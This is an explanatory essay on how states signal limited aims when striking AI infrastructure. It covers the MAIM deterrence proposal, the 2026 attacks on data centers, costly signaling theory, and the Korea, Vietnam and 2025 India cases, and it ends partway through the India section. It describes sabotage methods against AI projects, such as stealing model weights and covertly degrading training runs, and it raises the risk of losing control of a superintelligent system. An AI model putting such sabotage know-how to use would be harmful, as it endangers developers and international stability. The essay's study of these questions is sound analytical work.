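# Signaling limited aims during strikes on AI infrastructure

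## What is a limited strike, and why would a state strike AI infrastructure?

A limited strike is an attack that the attacker intends to stop after a bounded operation. States have used such strikes to punish a rival, answer an earlier attack or destroy a particular capability without starting a general war. Whether this works depends largely on how the target interprets the strike. A government that has just lost an air base or a data center does not know its attacker's plans, and it may have only hours to decide whether the attack is over or the start of a longer operation. An attacker signals limited aims to influence that judgment.

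The problem has recently reached AI infrastructure, meaning the chips, data centers, power supply and staff needed to train and run AI systems. In 2026 Iranian drones hit commercial data centers in the Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers. A separate debate, which began in March 2025, is about a state sabotaging a rival's most advanced AI work for fear of what that work might soon make possible. Strategy papers discuss this kind of sabotage, but no one has publicly shown that it has happened.

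### Means, duration and purpose

A strike can be limited in its means, duration or purpose. An attacker can limit its means by using a dozen drones instead of a thousand, or by hitting one building instead of a city. It can limit the duration by stopping after an hour, a night or an announced number of days. Its purpose is limited if it can get what it wants and then stop, as when it seeks revenge for an earlier raid or wants to destroy a single facility. A state that seeks victory in a war, the fall of the other government or lasting dominance has no such early stopping point. A state with limited aims accepts all three limits, while an expansive attacker uses its first strike to open a larger campaign.

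Suppose a state flies one drone into the substation that feeds a rival's largest AI training site. The attack lasts minutes and kills nobody. If the attacker wants only to answer a similar attack on itself, the strike is limited in every sense. But the attacker may instead want to hold the rival back for the few months its own AI project needs to pull permanently ahead. That aim has hardly any limit, even though the damage is the same.

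The target can count drones and craters, but it learns how long the attacks last only once they have stopped, which may be too late for a cabinet that must choose its reply that night. It can only infer the attacker's purpose.

### Signals, assurances and thresholds

A signal is an act or statement meant to change what the other side believes about one's intentions, such as a speech, a message through a neutral embassy or the choice of an empty building as the target. Many signals are easy to send whatever the sender intends. An attacker with wider aims can also announce that it has finished, and it gains if the target then delays its reply. A costly signal is one that a state with different intentions would find too expensive or too risky to send. For example, if an attacker lets its target learn the hour of a strike, the target can disperse its aircraft and ready its air defenses. A state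 starting a long campaign would lose much more from this than a state that wants one visible blow.

An assurance, the counterpart of a threat, is a promise that no further harm will follow if the other side holds back or complies. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, defines three related terms. Deterrence imposes penalties on an action to make it less attractive, a red line is the communicated trigger for a response, and a threat is a credible commitment to impose a penalty. Threats and assurances must go together, because a state that expects to suffer whatever it does has little reason to hold back.

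Escalation is a rise in the intensity or reach of a conflict. A threshold is a line that both sides recognize as separating one level of conflict from the next, such as the line between spying and sabotage, or between computer intrusion and explosives. If only the attacker believes it has stayed below a line, that line won't restrain the other side's response. This is a problem for AI because states' red lines are unclear, as *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes. The paper leaves open how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be.

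The attacker has to show that its strike is limited, but it chooses the timing and can prepare its messages in advance. The target has to respond without starting a larger war while working from early damage reports. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting American AI, calls for responses severe enough to do serious harm but proportionate enough to avoid a spiral of escalation. However, a response severe enough to discourage a second attack may also look like the start of a new campaign. Any response by force is also a strike, so the target must then persuade a nervous opponent that it, too, intends to stop.

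### AI infrastructure as a target

A frontier AI project tries to train the most capable AI systems, and much of that work happens in a few very large data centers. These need reliable electricity, cooling and high-capacity network links, and Mint's *Decoded* points out that damage to power distribution or cooling can disable a site even if its servers remain intact. An attacker can therefore choose between damaging equipment that the owner may be able to repair and destroying chips that the owner may be unable to replace.

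Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, explains why data centers are hard to defend. They have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, and those built for frontier AI can be much larger. Most are above ground, they cannot be moved, and replacing them is expensive and labor-intensive. A drone carrying a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026).

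A project also has parts that drones can't reach. Intruders can copy or corrupt its model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished system. Spies can tap its researchers' phones or bribe them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, consider the supply chain for advanced chips fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years.

In an ordinary war, a state might attack a data center for much the same reasons it would attack a power station. A data center may store military intelligence or run military software, and its loss disrupts payments, communications and morale. The law of war limits such attacks. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in that law quoted in *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026) on the Armenian website mitk.am, gives two conditions for treating a data center as a military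 objective. It must contribute effectively to military action, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage.

A state at peace might have a different motive. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* describes an "AI gap" in which progress is so fast that a lead of several months might bring a massive strategic advantage, and the state that is behind might attack its rival's infrastructure before the rival gains that advantage. This would be a preventive strike, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. The attacker would be reacting to a forecast that the people under attack might not share.

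Outsiders will often struggle to infer which of these motives a state had from the target alone. As Martin notes, "data center" covers buildings that host everyday cloud services and buildings made for training AI, and some do both. A state trying to stop a training run may also cut off banks and taxi firms, and one trying to disrupt commerce may also destroy supercomputers.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

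The best-known account of why states might attack AI projects in peacetime comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. In March 2025 they proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects.

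*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that builds such a system and keeps control of it may gain weapons or defenses that leave every other state at its mercy, perhaps even those with nuclear arms. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Both outcomes threaten its rivals' survival, so they will disable the project before finding out which one occurs, and the expectation that they will do so should discourage any state from starting. Rivals most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds the next.

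Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as both a description of the position states are already in and something governments should work to stabilize. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates these claims and breaks the descriptive one into three steps, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. China expects that a unilateral American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless; China therefore sabotages American projects enough to delay them by at least six months; and the United States backs down. Delaney's personal estimates are about 70 percent for the first step and about 60 percent for each of the others, given those before it, or roughly one in four for all three. The last step is the most relevant to signaling, because sabotage ends the dispute only if the victim chooses to accept it.

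States could sabotage a project in many ways, and the proposal arranges them on a ladder. The ladder below follows the 14 April 2025 revision of the paper's longer "expert" edition.

| Rung, from lowest to highest | Acts placed on it | Threshold crossed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and facilities | None |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights; secretly degrading training runs; making chips fail more often | Covert sabotage threshold |
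| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants; deleting code | Overt sabotage threshold |
| Physical attack | Kinetic strikes on data centers or their power plants | Kinetic threshold |
| Wider conflict | Large attacks on many data centers; threats to assets unrelated to AI | Escalation to broader hostilities |

Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks "likely unnecessary" and urge states to develop better cyberattacks so that they can avoid physical ones. Others are less sure that measures short of physical attack will be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that a threatened state that cannot carry out cyber sabotage, or cannot do enough damage with it, may see few other ways to ensure its survival. Delaney's list of possible attacks extends to the frequent assassination of leading researchers and to high-altitude nuclear detonations that would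 destroy electronics across a continent.

The proposal advises states on how to keep attacks contained. They should make the escalation ladder, and their readiness to use it, common knowledge so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They should build large AI data centers in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack does not endanger a city. And they should allow some transparency, such as inspections, so that rivals can distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only runs consumer services. Transparency is the closest the proposal comes to an assurance, since it gives the owner of an ordinary data center a way to avoid being attacked.

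The ladder ranks acts mainly by their means and visibility, not by their purpose. Stealing model weights and destroying a training site with a missile could each be meant to slow a rival for a year or to keep it down for good. If states agreed on the rungs, a victim would know how far the attacker had escalated but would still have to guess where it meant to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues list preparing cyberattacks on data centers as a "tame" technical task, but they put defining thresholds and signaling intent among the "wicked" problems, which have no clear boundaries or tests of success.

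The proposal's wording has changed since the spring of 2025, but its core has not. The April text introduces MAIM as a regime "resembling" nuclear mutual assured destruction. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja called that parallel pedagogical and stressed that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on disabling a project before it is finished, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear program. They also added signaling as a purpose of sabotage. Early, milder interventions would communicate rising discomfort and, where talks had failed, "act as a message that a line has been crossed". The April text asks states to clarify the escalation ladder, but the September essay says ambiguity about red lines can also be an asset. These changes make signaling more central to the scheme, and probably harder, because the same intrusion now has to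 damage a project, warn its owner and avoid looking like the start of a war.

### What states have attacked so far

The attacks of 2026 began in March, when Iranian drones struck Amazon's commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. By autumn such attacks had spread to the war in Ukraine. On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data center owned by the hosting company MiroHost (Stokel-Walker, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*). Only about one in twenty of the company's customers were affected, because it had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

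Ukraine's campaign followed in October and is the closest any state has openly come to attacking a rival's AI program. Between 8 and 11 October, its drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. On 14 October they hit a site at Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, the country's biggest bank and, with Yandex, its leading AI developer. On 18 October they hit a data center in St. Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte. The Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers, according to a Reuters report, KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. State media had said in 2024 that Balakovo would host Russia's most powerful machine, which is due to start work in 2027.

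Reuters wrote that the attacks appeared to target Moscow's AI ambitions. The strike on Balakovo fits that reading better than the strikes on other sites do. Sberbank said that all its services continued normally, and if so, much of the site's value as a target lay in its future use. The rest of the pattern looks more like retaliation and economic pressure. Kyiv says it was responding to Russian attacks on its own data sites, which is consistent with the dates, and Ukraine had already been hitting refineries and online retailers' warehouses. According to mitk.am, a senior official told reporters anonymously that Ukraine wanted to show the Russians that two could play this game. That remark is a kind of signal, but it offers no assurance that Ukraine would stop if Russia did.

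The target was also behind the frontier. Sberbank estimates that Russian models trail the American and Chinese leaders by up to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university cited by Martin estimates a lag of as much as three to five years. Yandex's supercomputers ran on Nvidia A100 chips, which date from 2020. Martin expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global race, though they may well hurt Russia, which cannot easily replace the chips under Western sanctions. When Reuters reported on 14 October, neither company had said whether its supercomputers were damaged. By 11 November, The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) listed the attacks among the problems of an industry already short of chips and electricity.

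As of mid-November 2026, there is no public record of a state striking a rival's frontier AI project to stop it. This is fairly good evidence that no state has done so with missiles or drones, since a burning data center is hard to hide. It is much weaker evidence about covert sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference. A developer whose new model disappoints may therefore never learn whether anyone tampered with it.

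## Why would a target believe that the attacker will stop?

A target has good reason to doubt an attacker's promise to stop. An attacker with wider aims gains from making that promise falsely, so honest and dishonest attackers will say much the same things. An honest attacker may also change its mind if the strike goes better than expected. Most research on these problems comes from the study of coercion, in which one state uses threats or force to influence another's choices.

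### Threats and assurances

The idea that a threat needs a matching assurance goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). In the chapter "The Art of Commitment", he argues that a threat is meant to give somebody a choice. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes he will live if he stops. Schelling had seen threats fail this way at home, where he sometimes warned a child of his anger, only for another to point out that "Daddy's mad already".

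The target of a strike is in a similar position, since it has already suffered. The attacker wants to deter a full reply and offers safety in return. But Schelling says in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the book's opening chapter, that pain must appear to depend on the victim's behavior. A government that thinks it did nothing to provoke the first strike will struggle to see how good behavior would prevent the next.

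Schelling also explains why some assurances are easier to believe than others. A state that deters an attack across a border confirms its assurance every day that the other side stays back and nobody shoots. Making a rival do something, which Schelling calls "compellence", is harder. A state that demands a retreat of one mile has to show that it won't demand a second, and before the retreat its only evidence is a long record of keeping its word. An attacker that has just struck is in no better position, because the strike ended any record it had of holding fire.

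A failed assurance can be worse than none. Schelling observes that an enemy who thinks an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner.

### Signals that cost something

If words alone are not believable, the attacker can try to make its message credible by accepting a loss or the risk of one. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways of doing so. Leaders can sink costs, which means taking the loss up front, as when they mobilize troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to be punished later, usually by their own public, if they do not follow through.

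Scholars have mostly studied these signals as ways to show resolve, but showing restraint requires different sacrifices. Mobilizing an army is expensive, but it doesn't show restraint, because an attacker with broad aims needs the army anyway. An attacker with limited aims has to give up something it would need only for a longer campaign, for instance by sending its bombers home after one raid.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair: installment costs, which the sender incurs over time, and reducible costs, which the sender may later be able to lower. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. A modest gesture can therefore sometimes help, but attackers can't rely on one.

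Tied hands may constrain an attacker less. A president who announces on television that the operation is over would be embarrassed to resume it, but the embarrassment might not be enough to prevent it. In the survey experiments of *Backing Out or Backing In?*, presidents lost support if they entered a conflict after promising to stay out, but they lost more if they made a threat and dropped it. A leader who resumes bombing can also claim that the enemy's response changed the situation. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) notes that some scholars doubt more generally whether the fear of punishment at home makes a useful signal at all.

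### When should the target hold back?

An invented example shows how much a target can learn from a restrained opening. Suppose the target initially sees a 30% chance that its attacker has expansive aims. It believes a limited attacker would open with restraint 90% of the time and an expansive one 50% of the time, because some expansive attackers would hide their plans.

In a hypothetical 100 such attacks, 30 come from expansive attackers, and 15 of those open with restraint. The other 70 come from limited attackers, and 63 of those open with restraint. After seeing restraint, the target should therefore put the chance of an expansive attacker at 15/78, or about 19%. An unrestrained opening would have raised it to 15/22, or about 68%.

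Whether 19% is low enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. The target can reply in full to an attacker that was going to stop, and pay the cost of a needless escalation, C. Or it can hold back against an attacker that was going to continue, and suffer a loss, L. If *p* is the probability that the attacker is expansive, then replying in full has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × L. The target does better to reply in full when

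*p* × L > (1 − *p*) × C, which is the same as *p* > C/(C + L).

If C is 1 and L is 4, the target replies in full when its estimate that the attacker is expansive is above 20%. The attacker's restraint lowers that estimate from 30% to 19%, which narrowly prevents an escalation. If the target thought that expansive attackers open with restraint 53% of the time instead of 50%, its estimate would be slightly above 20% and it would reply in full. If it thought both types were equally likely to show restraint, its estimate would stay at 30%.

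Restraint reassures the target only to the extent that an attacker with expansive aims would not imitate it, so it matters how much the attacker gives up by showing restraint. Reassurance also depends on the size of L. If L is 99 times C, the target should reply in full whenever it sees more than a 1% chance that the attacker's aims are expansive. This makes reassurance difficult when both sides think an AI project could decide their rivalry, because L could then be very large.

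A quiet day after the strike can help the attacker show that its aims are limited. Suppose that here too, 90% of limited attackers and 50% of expansive ones would allow a quiet day, regardless of what they did the night before. After such a day, the target's estimate of the chance that the attacker is expansive falls to about 12%. But the target has to be willing to wait a day before replying, and its generals may warn that its missiles won't survive that long.

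The rule ignores that a target that doesn't answer a limited strike may look like an easy victim for the next one. Todd Sechser, whose work Cebul and colleagues build on, argues that weak states often resist strong ones to build a reputation for toughness. If looking weak makes holding back 0.25 worse for the target in the example, a needless escalation is only 0.75 worse than holding back. The threshold then drops to 0.75/4.75, or about 16%, so the target replies in full at 19%.

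Governments don't always weigh costs so calmly. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang used survey experiments to test whether an attack can provoke its target, making it more willing to fight. They found strong evidence that provocation exists, and suggestive evidence that it arises from concern for honor, vengeance and reputation. A strike meant to look mild can still make people angry. People also read signals differently, and *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018) urges scholars to build those differences into their theories. Two cabinets looking at the same damage could start from different estimates of the chance that the attacker will stop, such as 10% and 40%.

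### When the attacker may change its mind

An attacker's purpose can change during a war, although the example treats it as fixed. Schelling warns that starting a coercive campaign disturbs the situation, brings surprises and tempts a government to revise its aims. Suppose a state plans a single night of bombing and finds by morning that it has destroyed most of its rival's air defenses. Its promise to stop was sincere, but continuing to bomb is now much less risky.

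Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The target may know exactly what the attacker wants today and still doubt that the attacker will want the same thing next month. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyzes a state that is weak now but will soon be strong. To avoid a war, it has to promise its stronger rival at least as much as the rival could win by fighting now. Once it is strong, it will want to break that promise. The rival foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage.

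Suppose two states divide 100 units of some benefit each year. By fighting now, the stronger state could secure 60 units a year permanently, even after its losses in the war, so it will accept a peaceful deal only if it gets at least 60 a year. But next year the other state will be strong enough to take 80 by force, and it will then have no reason to leave its rival more than about 20, whatever it promised. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

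Powell finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over things that affect later bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. All three involve a large and rapid shift in power.

A strike can cause such a shift by itself. If it destroys radars, missiles or scarce chips, the attacker is stronger afterwards and can threaten more. The more the attack succeeds, the less the attacker's assurance is worth. A costly signal helps only partly, because it shows what the attacker wants now. Cebul and colleagues similarly argue that resolving uncertainty about a state's intentions can prevent wars that arise from that uncertainty, but not wars that arise from commitment problems. They suggest that a state may still benefit from keeping its word after the balance of power has moved in its favor, if it will need others to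 trust it in later disputes and values that trust enough.

*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017) uses a mathematical model to analyze when states need threats and when they need assurances. Threats are widely useful because there are usually several settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat helps a state get a better one. Assurances are necessary only when war would follow without them, which can happen because power is shifting or because the parties place too little value on a compromise. A limited strike may create both conditions, since it can change the balance of power and make compromise unpopular.

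An assurance can also be a lie. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* includes the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, when Hitler said that this German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia was his last territorial demand in Europe. Britain and France accepted the transfer, and Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications along with the territory. German troops occupied Prague less than six months later. Governments that remember this case will ask what an attacker could do next if they believed its assurance.

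### Are stronger attackers harder to believe?

A powerful state can easily convince a target that it will carry out a threat, but may find it harder to convince the target that it will stop. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the assurance dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make its threat believable can weaken its promise not to punish a target that complies. Moving a second aircraft carrier into range shows that the first strike was serious, but it also positions forces for a longer campaign. According to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, an account of Pauly's book of that name, strong states get their way by coercion only about a third of the time.

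Max Abrahms, whom Cebul and colleagues also discuss, argues that people confuse extreme means with extreme ends, so a target of extreme violence assumes that its attacker has extreme aims. Cebul and colleagues think that even a rational government would doubt that a stronger attacker will stop. A stronger state is more likely to win a war, so it has less to lose by making a new demand after the target has given way. In their view, such a state has to rely on a reputation for restraint, which it builds by leaving compliant targets alone.

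Cebul and colleagues tested this in March 2018 with an online survey of 1,028 Americans, a sample chosen to be nationally representative. Respondents played a foreign policy adviser in a fictional crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatened "more active measures" if the United States refused and promised peaceful relations once the matter was settled.

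The experiment randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over the Paracel Islands, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for better terms. Respondents rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused the demand and if it gave in. They also chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to resisting at all costs. The table shows how the average answers changed, adjusted for respondents' age, politics and other traits.

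| Answer | Effect of Chinese superiority | Effect of a record of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that China would stop if the United States gave in (five points) | −0.21 | +0.35 |
| Belief that China would act if the United States refused (five points) | +0.45 | −0.07, not distinguishable from zero |
| Willingness to resist (four points) | −0.20 | −0.25 |

Respondents found China's promises of restraint less believable when China was stronger, but the effect was small, about a fifth of a point. The evidence for it was also weaker than the evidence for the effect of China's record. Without adjustment for personal traits, the effect was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level once the researchers corrected for running several tests. It also narrowly missed that level among the 296 respondents over 40 with a college degree, whom the researchers used as a rough stand-in for policymakers.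 The estimated effect was larger in that group, but the group was too small to estimate the effect precisely.

Strength also made China's threat more believable by about twice as much as it made the assurance less believable, and respondents became more willing to give in overall. A record of restraint made them about 13% less willing to resist, without measurably weakening the threat. The experiment supports the claim that stronger states are harder to trust, but not the claim that strength makes coercion less effective overall. However, it tested a demand made before any violence. After deadly strikes, a government might give less weight to a five-year-old agreement about islands, or more weight to the attacker's remaining bombers.

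Real cases suggest that fear of a strong state's later demands can strongly affect whether a target complies. Cebul and colleagues cite Robert Jervis's argument that Washington undercut its threats against Iraq in 2002 and 2003 because it would not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he disarmed. Libya's Muammar al-Gadhafi sought and received assurances of that kind before he dismantled his nuclear program. The United States intervened against his government in 2011, arguably breaking those assurances and giving later targets a reason to doubt similar promises.

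The poor success rate of powerful states is weaker evidence of distrust in their assurances than it appears. Some targets may doubt the threat itself, because carrying it out requires so little sacrifice from a superpower. Also, a state that fears a superpower and trusts its assurance may often give way before anyone records a crisis, so the disputes that scholars count would include too many targets that had already decided to resist.

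### Korea, autumn 1950

The United States faced most of these difficulties when it tried to reassure China during the Korean War. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American forces intervened under the United Nations flag to drive the invaders back. President Truman also sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, less than six months after saying that the United States would not get involved in China's civil war. Beijing, which was preparing to take Taiwan, had reason to doubt that American assurances would last.

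In September an American landing at Inchon shattered the North Korean army. Washington then expanded its aim from restoring South Korea to unifying the peninsula, the kind of mid-course change that Schelling describes. On 3 October Zhou Enlai, China's premier, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the old border between North and South. American officials discounted the warning. American troops crossed on 7 October, and Chinese forces began entering Korea on 19 October.

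American leaders had said repeatedly that they did not want a wider war. Truman said so in a broadcast on 1 September, and on 16 November he declared that the United States had never intended to carry the fighting into China. But by then Chinese and United Nations troops had been in combat for three weeks. General MacArthur resumed his advance toward the Chinese border on 24 November, and a huge Chinese offensive drove his army back.

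Cebul and colleagues quote a 1992 study of Mao Zedong's wartime telegrams in which Thomas Christensen argues that the crossing of the parallel was decisive because it convinced Mao that the United States was aggressive. Mao came to think that war with the Americans was inevitable, and he dismissed their later promises. In the terms of the earlier example, his estimate of the probability that the attacker had expansive aims had risen so far that a statement from Washington could not bring it back below the line.

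Even if Mao believed Truman, however, an American army on the Yalu River, which separates Korea from China's industrial northeast, would have remained a danger under any later president. If this explanation is right, Korea was a commitment problem, and better wording or an earlier broadcast would have changed little.

In other explanations, American assurances mattered less. China began gathering an army near the Korean border in July, well before the crossing, though a cautious government might have done the same just in case. Some historians think Mao wanted to expel the Americans from Korea for ideological and domestic reasons. If so, perhaps no assurance would have satisfied him. Mao also had to consider his allies, since Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, and Stalin were both asking him to help North Korea, and China depended on the Soviet Union for modern weapons.

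The telegrams do not fully settle the matter, because Mao wanted arms and air cover from Stalin and so had reason to stress the American threat when writing to him. But it is hard to believe that Truman's November statement could have worked, because he made it while his army was still moving toward China. A halt at the parallel would have been a much stronger assurance, similar to the limits Washington later placed on bombing near the Chinese border during the Vietnam War. Whether a halt would have kept China out depends on how firmly Mao had made up his mind by early October, which historians still dispute.

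## What can the choice of targets say?

A halt at the 38th parallel would have given Mao evidence of limited aims that he could check himself. An attacker that uses missiles or aircraft can offer similar evidence by hitting some places and leaving others alone. The side under attack can often inspect the damage within hours, but it can't inspect the attacker's reasons for choosing those places.

A strike looks more limited if its targets have a clear link to the offense it answers, if they are far from the rival's leaders and nuclear forces, and if few people are likely to die there. Repairable damage also helps, because it leaves the rival able to defend itself later. The targets should also form a set with an obvious boundary, so that the rival can see that the attacker stopped on purpose and didn't run out of missiles. An attacker can rarely meet all these conditions. For example, destroying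 a radar on an empty hilltop may kill few people or none, but it opens a path for bombers.

### Punishment that fits the offense

Schelling wrote about the link between a reprisal and its cause in "The Idiom of Military Action", another chapter of *Arms and Influence*. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long passages of it. Schelling had heard that when a farm dog kills a chicken, the farmer ties the dead bird around the dog's neck. A spanking might be just as unpleasant, but the chicken connects the penalty with the offense. Governments behave similarly. If Moscow restricted the travel of American diplomats, Washington's first thought was to restrict Soviet diplomats, not to retaliate over fisheries. A reply in kind makes clear what it is responding to, and the other side can hope that it will end once the two sides are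 even.

Schelling's main example was an American raid in August 1964. After a reported attack by North Vietnamese patrol boats on the destroyer USS Maddox in the Tonkin Gulf, American aircraft struck the North's naval bases. President Johnson said on television that the response would be "limited and fitting" and that the United States sought no wider war. Schelling admired the raid because it hit facilities connected with the reported attack and then stopped. According to an April 2024 essay in the New Statesman, he thought that several days of attacks on varied targets would have spoiled this neatness. In *The Big Fist*, Delmar quotes Schelling's description of the raid as a message that Hanoi and Beijing would receive "with high fidelity".

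There was little evidence for that confidence. Schelling noted that all but one of the 33 senators on two committees approved of the raid, as did some Europeans. But he also wrote that the North Vietnamese and Chinese were the critics who mattered most, and he could only guess at their opinion. Hanoi had little reason to see the raid as a fitting response, because the attack Johnson was answering had not happened. The raid also set a precedent for later ones and helped build support for them in Congress, so if Hanoi took it for the start of a larger campaign, that view was more accurate than the senators'.

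Schelling wrote that a government might even hope for an excuse to carry out a neat reprisal, because it could use the reprisal to make a much broader threat. According to the New Statesman essay, the message also depends on how much damage the attack does. Too little damage makes the attacker look timid or weak, and too much risks a wider war. The attacker only partly controls the damage, since defenders may shoot down most of its missiles and a supposedly empty building may be full of people.

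### Limits that need no conversation

Two enemies can sometimes agree on a limit without discussing it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) tested a simple version of this problem. He gave people a map and asked each to imagine commanding one of two opposing forces. Without communicating, they had to draw the line their troops would occupy, and only matching lines would avoid a battle. On each side, 14 people drew the line exactly along the river. The other 15 people, counting both sides, drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings of opponents among them produced a match. The roads didn't help people coordinate because the map had several and nothing indicated which one to use.

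In another of Schelling's problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax without talking. Most chose to pay $10 and $15, in proportion to their incomes. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, that answer became less obvious, and most people on both sides split the tax equally instead. He put these questions informally to small groups who were not under attack, but the results still suggest why an attacker that hits a mixture of barracks, bridges and broadcasting towers may have trouble showing what rule it is following.

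The limits Schelling found in real wars were similarly simple. "No gas" is an easier rule to guess than "some gas", which leaves open how much, where and against whom. In Korea, the United States didn't bomb across the Yalu River, which was also a national border. The other side didn't attack American bases in Japan or bomb the vital area around the port of Pusan. Both armies fought as hard as they could within those limits, so a limit of this kind can restrict where and how two sides fight even in an enormous war.

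An attacker that spares every military base sets a clear limit that its rival can notice. If it hits three bases out of thirty, the rival has to guess why it chose those three and whether it will hit more. Data centers that serve both banks and AI researchers don't provide such a clear limit.

### Bombing near the Chinese border in 1965

The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in March 1965, with the Korean disaster in mind. It kept its aircraft out of a strip some 25 to 30 miles deep along the Chinese border. The strip gave pilots a margin for error, and Beijing could see over weeks and months that the bombing stayed clear of China. But the limit applied only to bombing. China had entered the Korean War because an army was marching north, and the pattern of air raids couldn't show whether the United States would also send an army into North Vietnam.

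Beijing answered in April, when its premier, Zhou Enlai, asked Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, to carry a warning to Washington. Johnson postponed Ayub's visit, so at the end of May China's foreign minister gave the message to the British chargé d'affaires in Beijing, and Britain passed it on. The message was that China would not start a war with the United States but was prepared for one, and that if American aircraft bombed China, the war would have no limits. *Informing the Enemy* (Hershberg and Chen 2005) covers this year of Sino-American signaling.

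*Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66*, an article in the *China Quarterly*, argues that China and the United States each feared a collision and reached a tacit understanding to limit their involvement, through subtle public signals and, quite possibly, confidential messages. The understanding still allowed a great deal of fighting. The American commitment grew during 1965 from 23,000 advisers to 184,000 combat troops, according to The National Interest's *America's Last 'Pivot' to Asia*. China sent North Vietnam weapons and, according to historians cited by Shao and Zhang, hundreds of thousands of air defense and logistics troops. A Chinese official who studied the bombing in the spring of 1965 could reasonably have concluded that Washington didn't want a war with China, but he couldn't have learned from it how large the war in Vietnam would become.

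It is harder to show that the limits kept China out. *WASHINGTON DETERRED* argues that Chinese leaders wanted to avoid war anyway and would probably have intervened only if they believed they were defending themselves. On this view, American caution was self-defeating because it badly weakened the war effort to prevent something unlikely. But the paper also accepts that very energetic action against the North carried a substantial possibility of Chinese intervention. If China would fight only when it felt threatened, keeping bombers away from its border was a sensible way to avoid threatening it. The argument is better support for the claim that the limits hurt the war effort than for the claim that Beijing ignored them.

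### India's strikes of 7 May 2025

India tried to show restraint toward Pakistan, another nuclear power, but both sides had far less time to study the pattern of targets. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which has a long record of supporting militant groups, and on 7 May it launched Operation Sindoor against nine sites. At 1:44 that morning, India's Ministry of Defence published *OPERATION SINDOOR* (2025), which described the sites as terrorist infrastructure used to plan attacks on India. The statement called the action "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said that India had hit no Pakistani military facilities.

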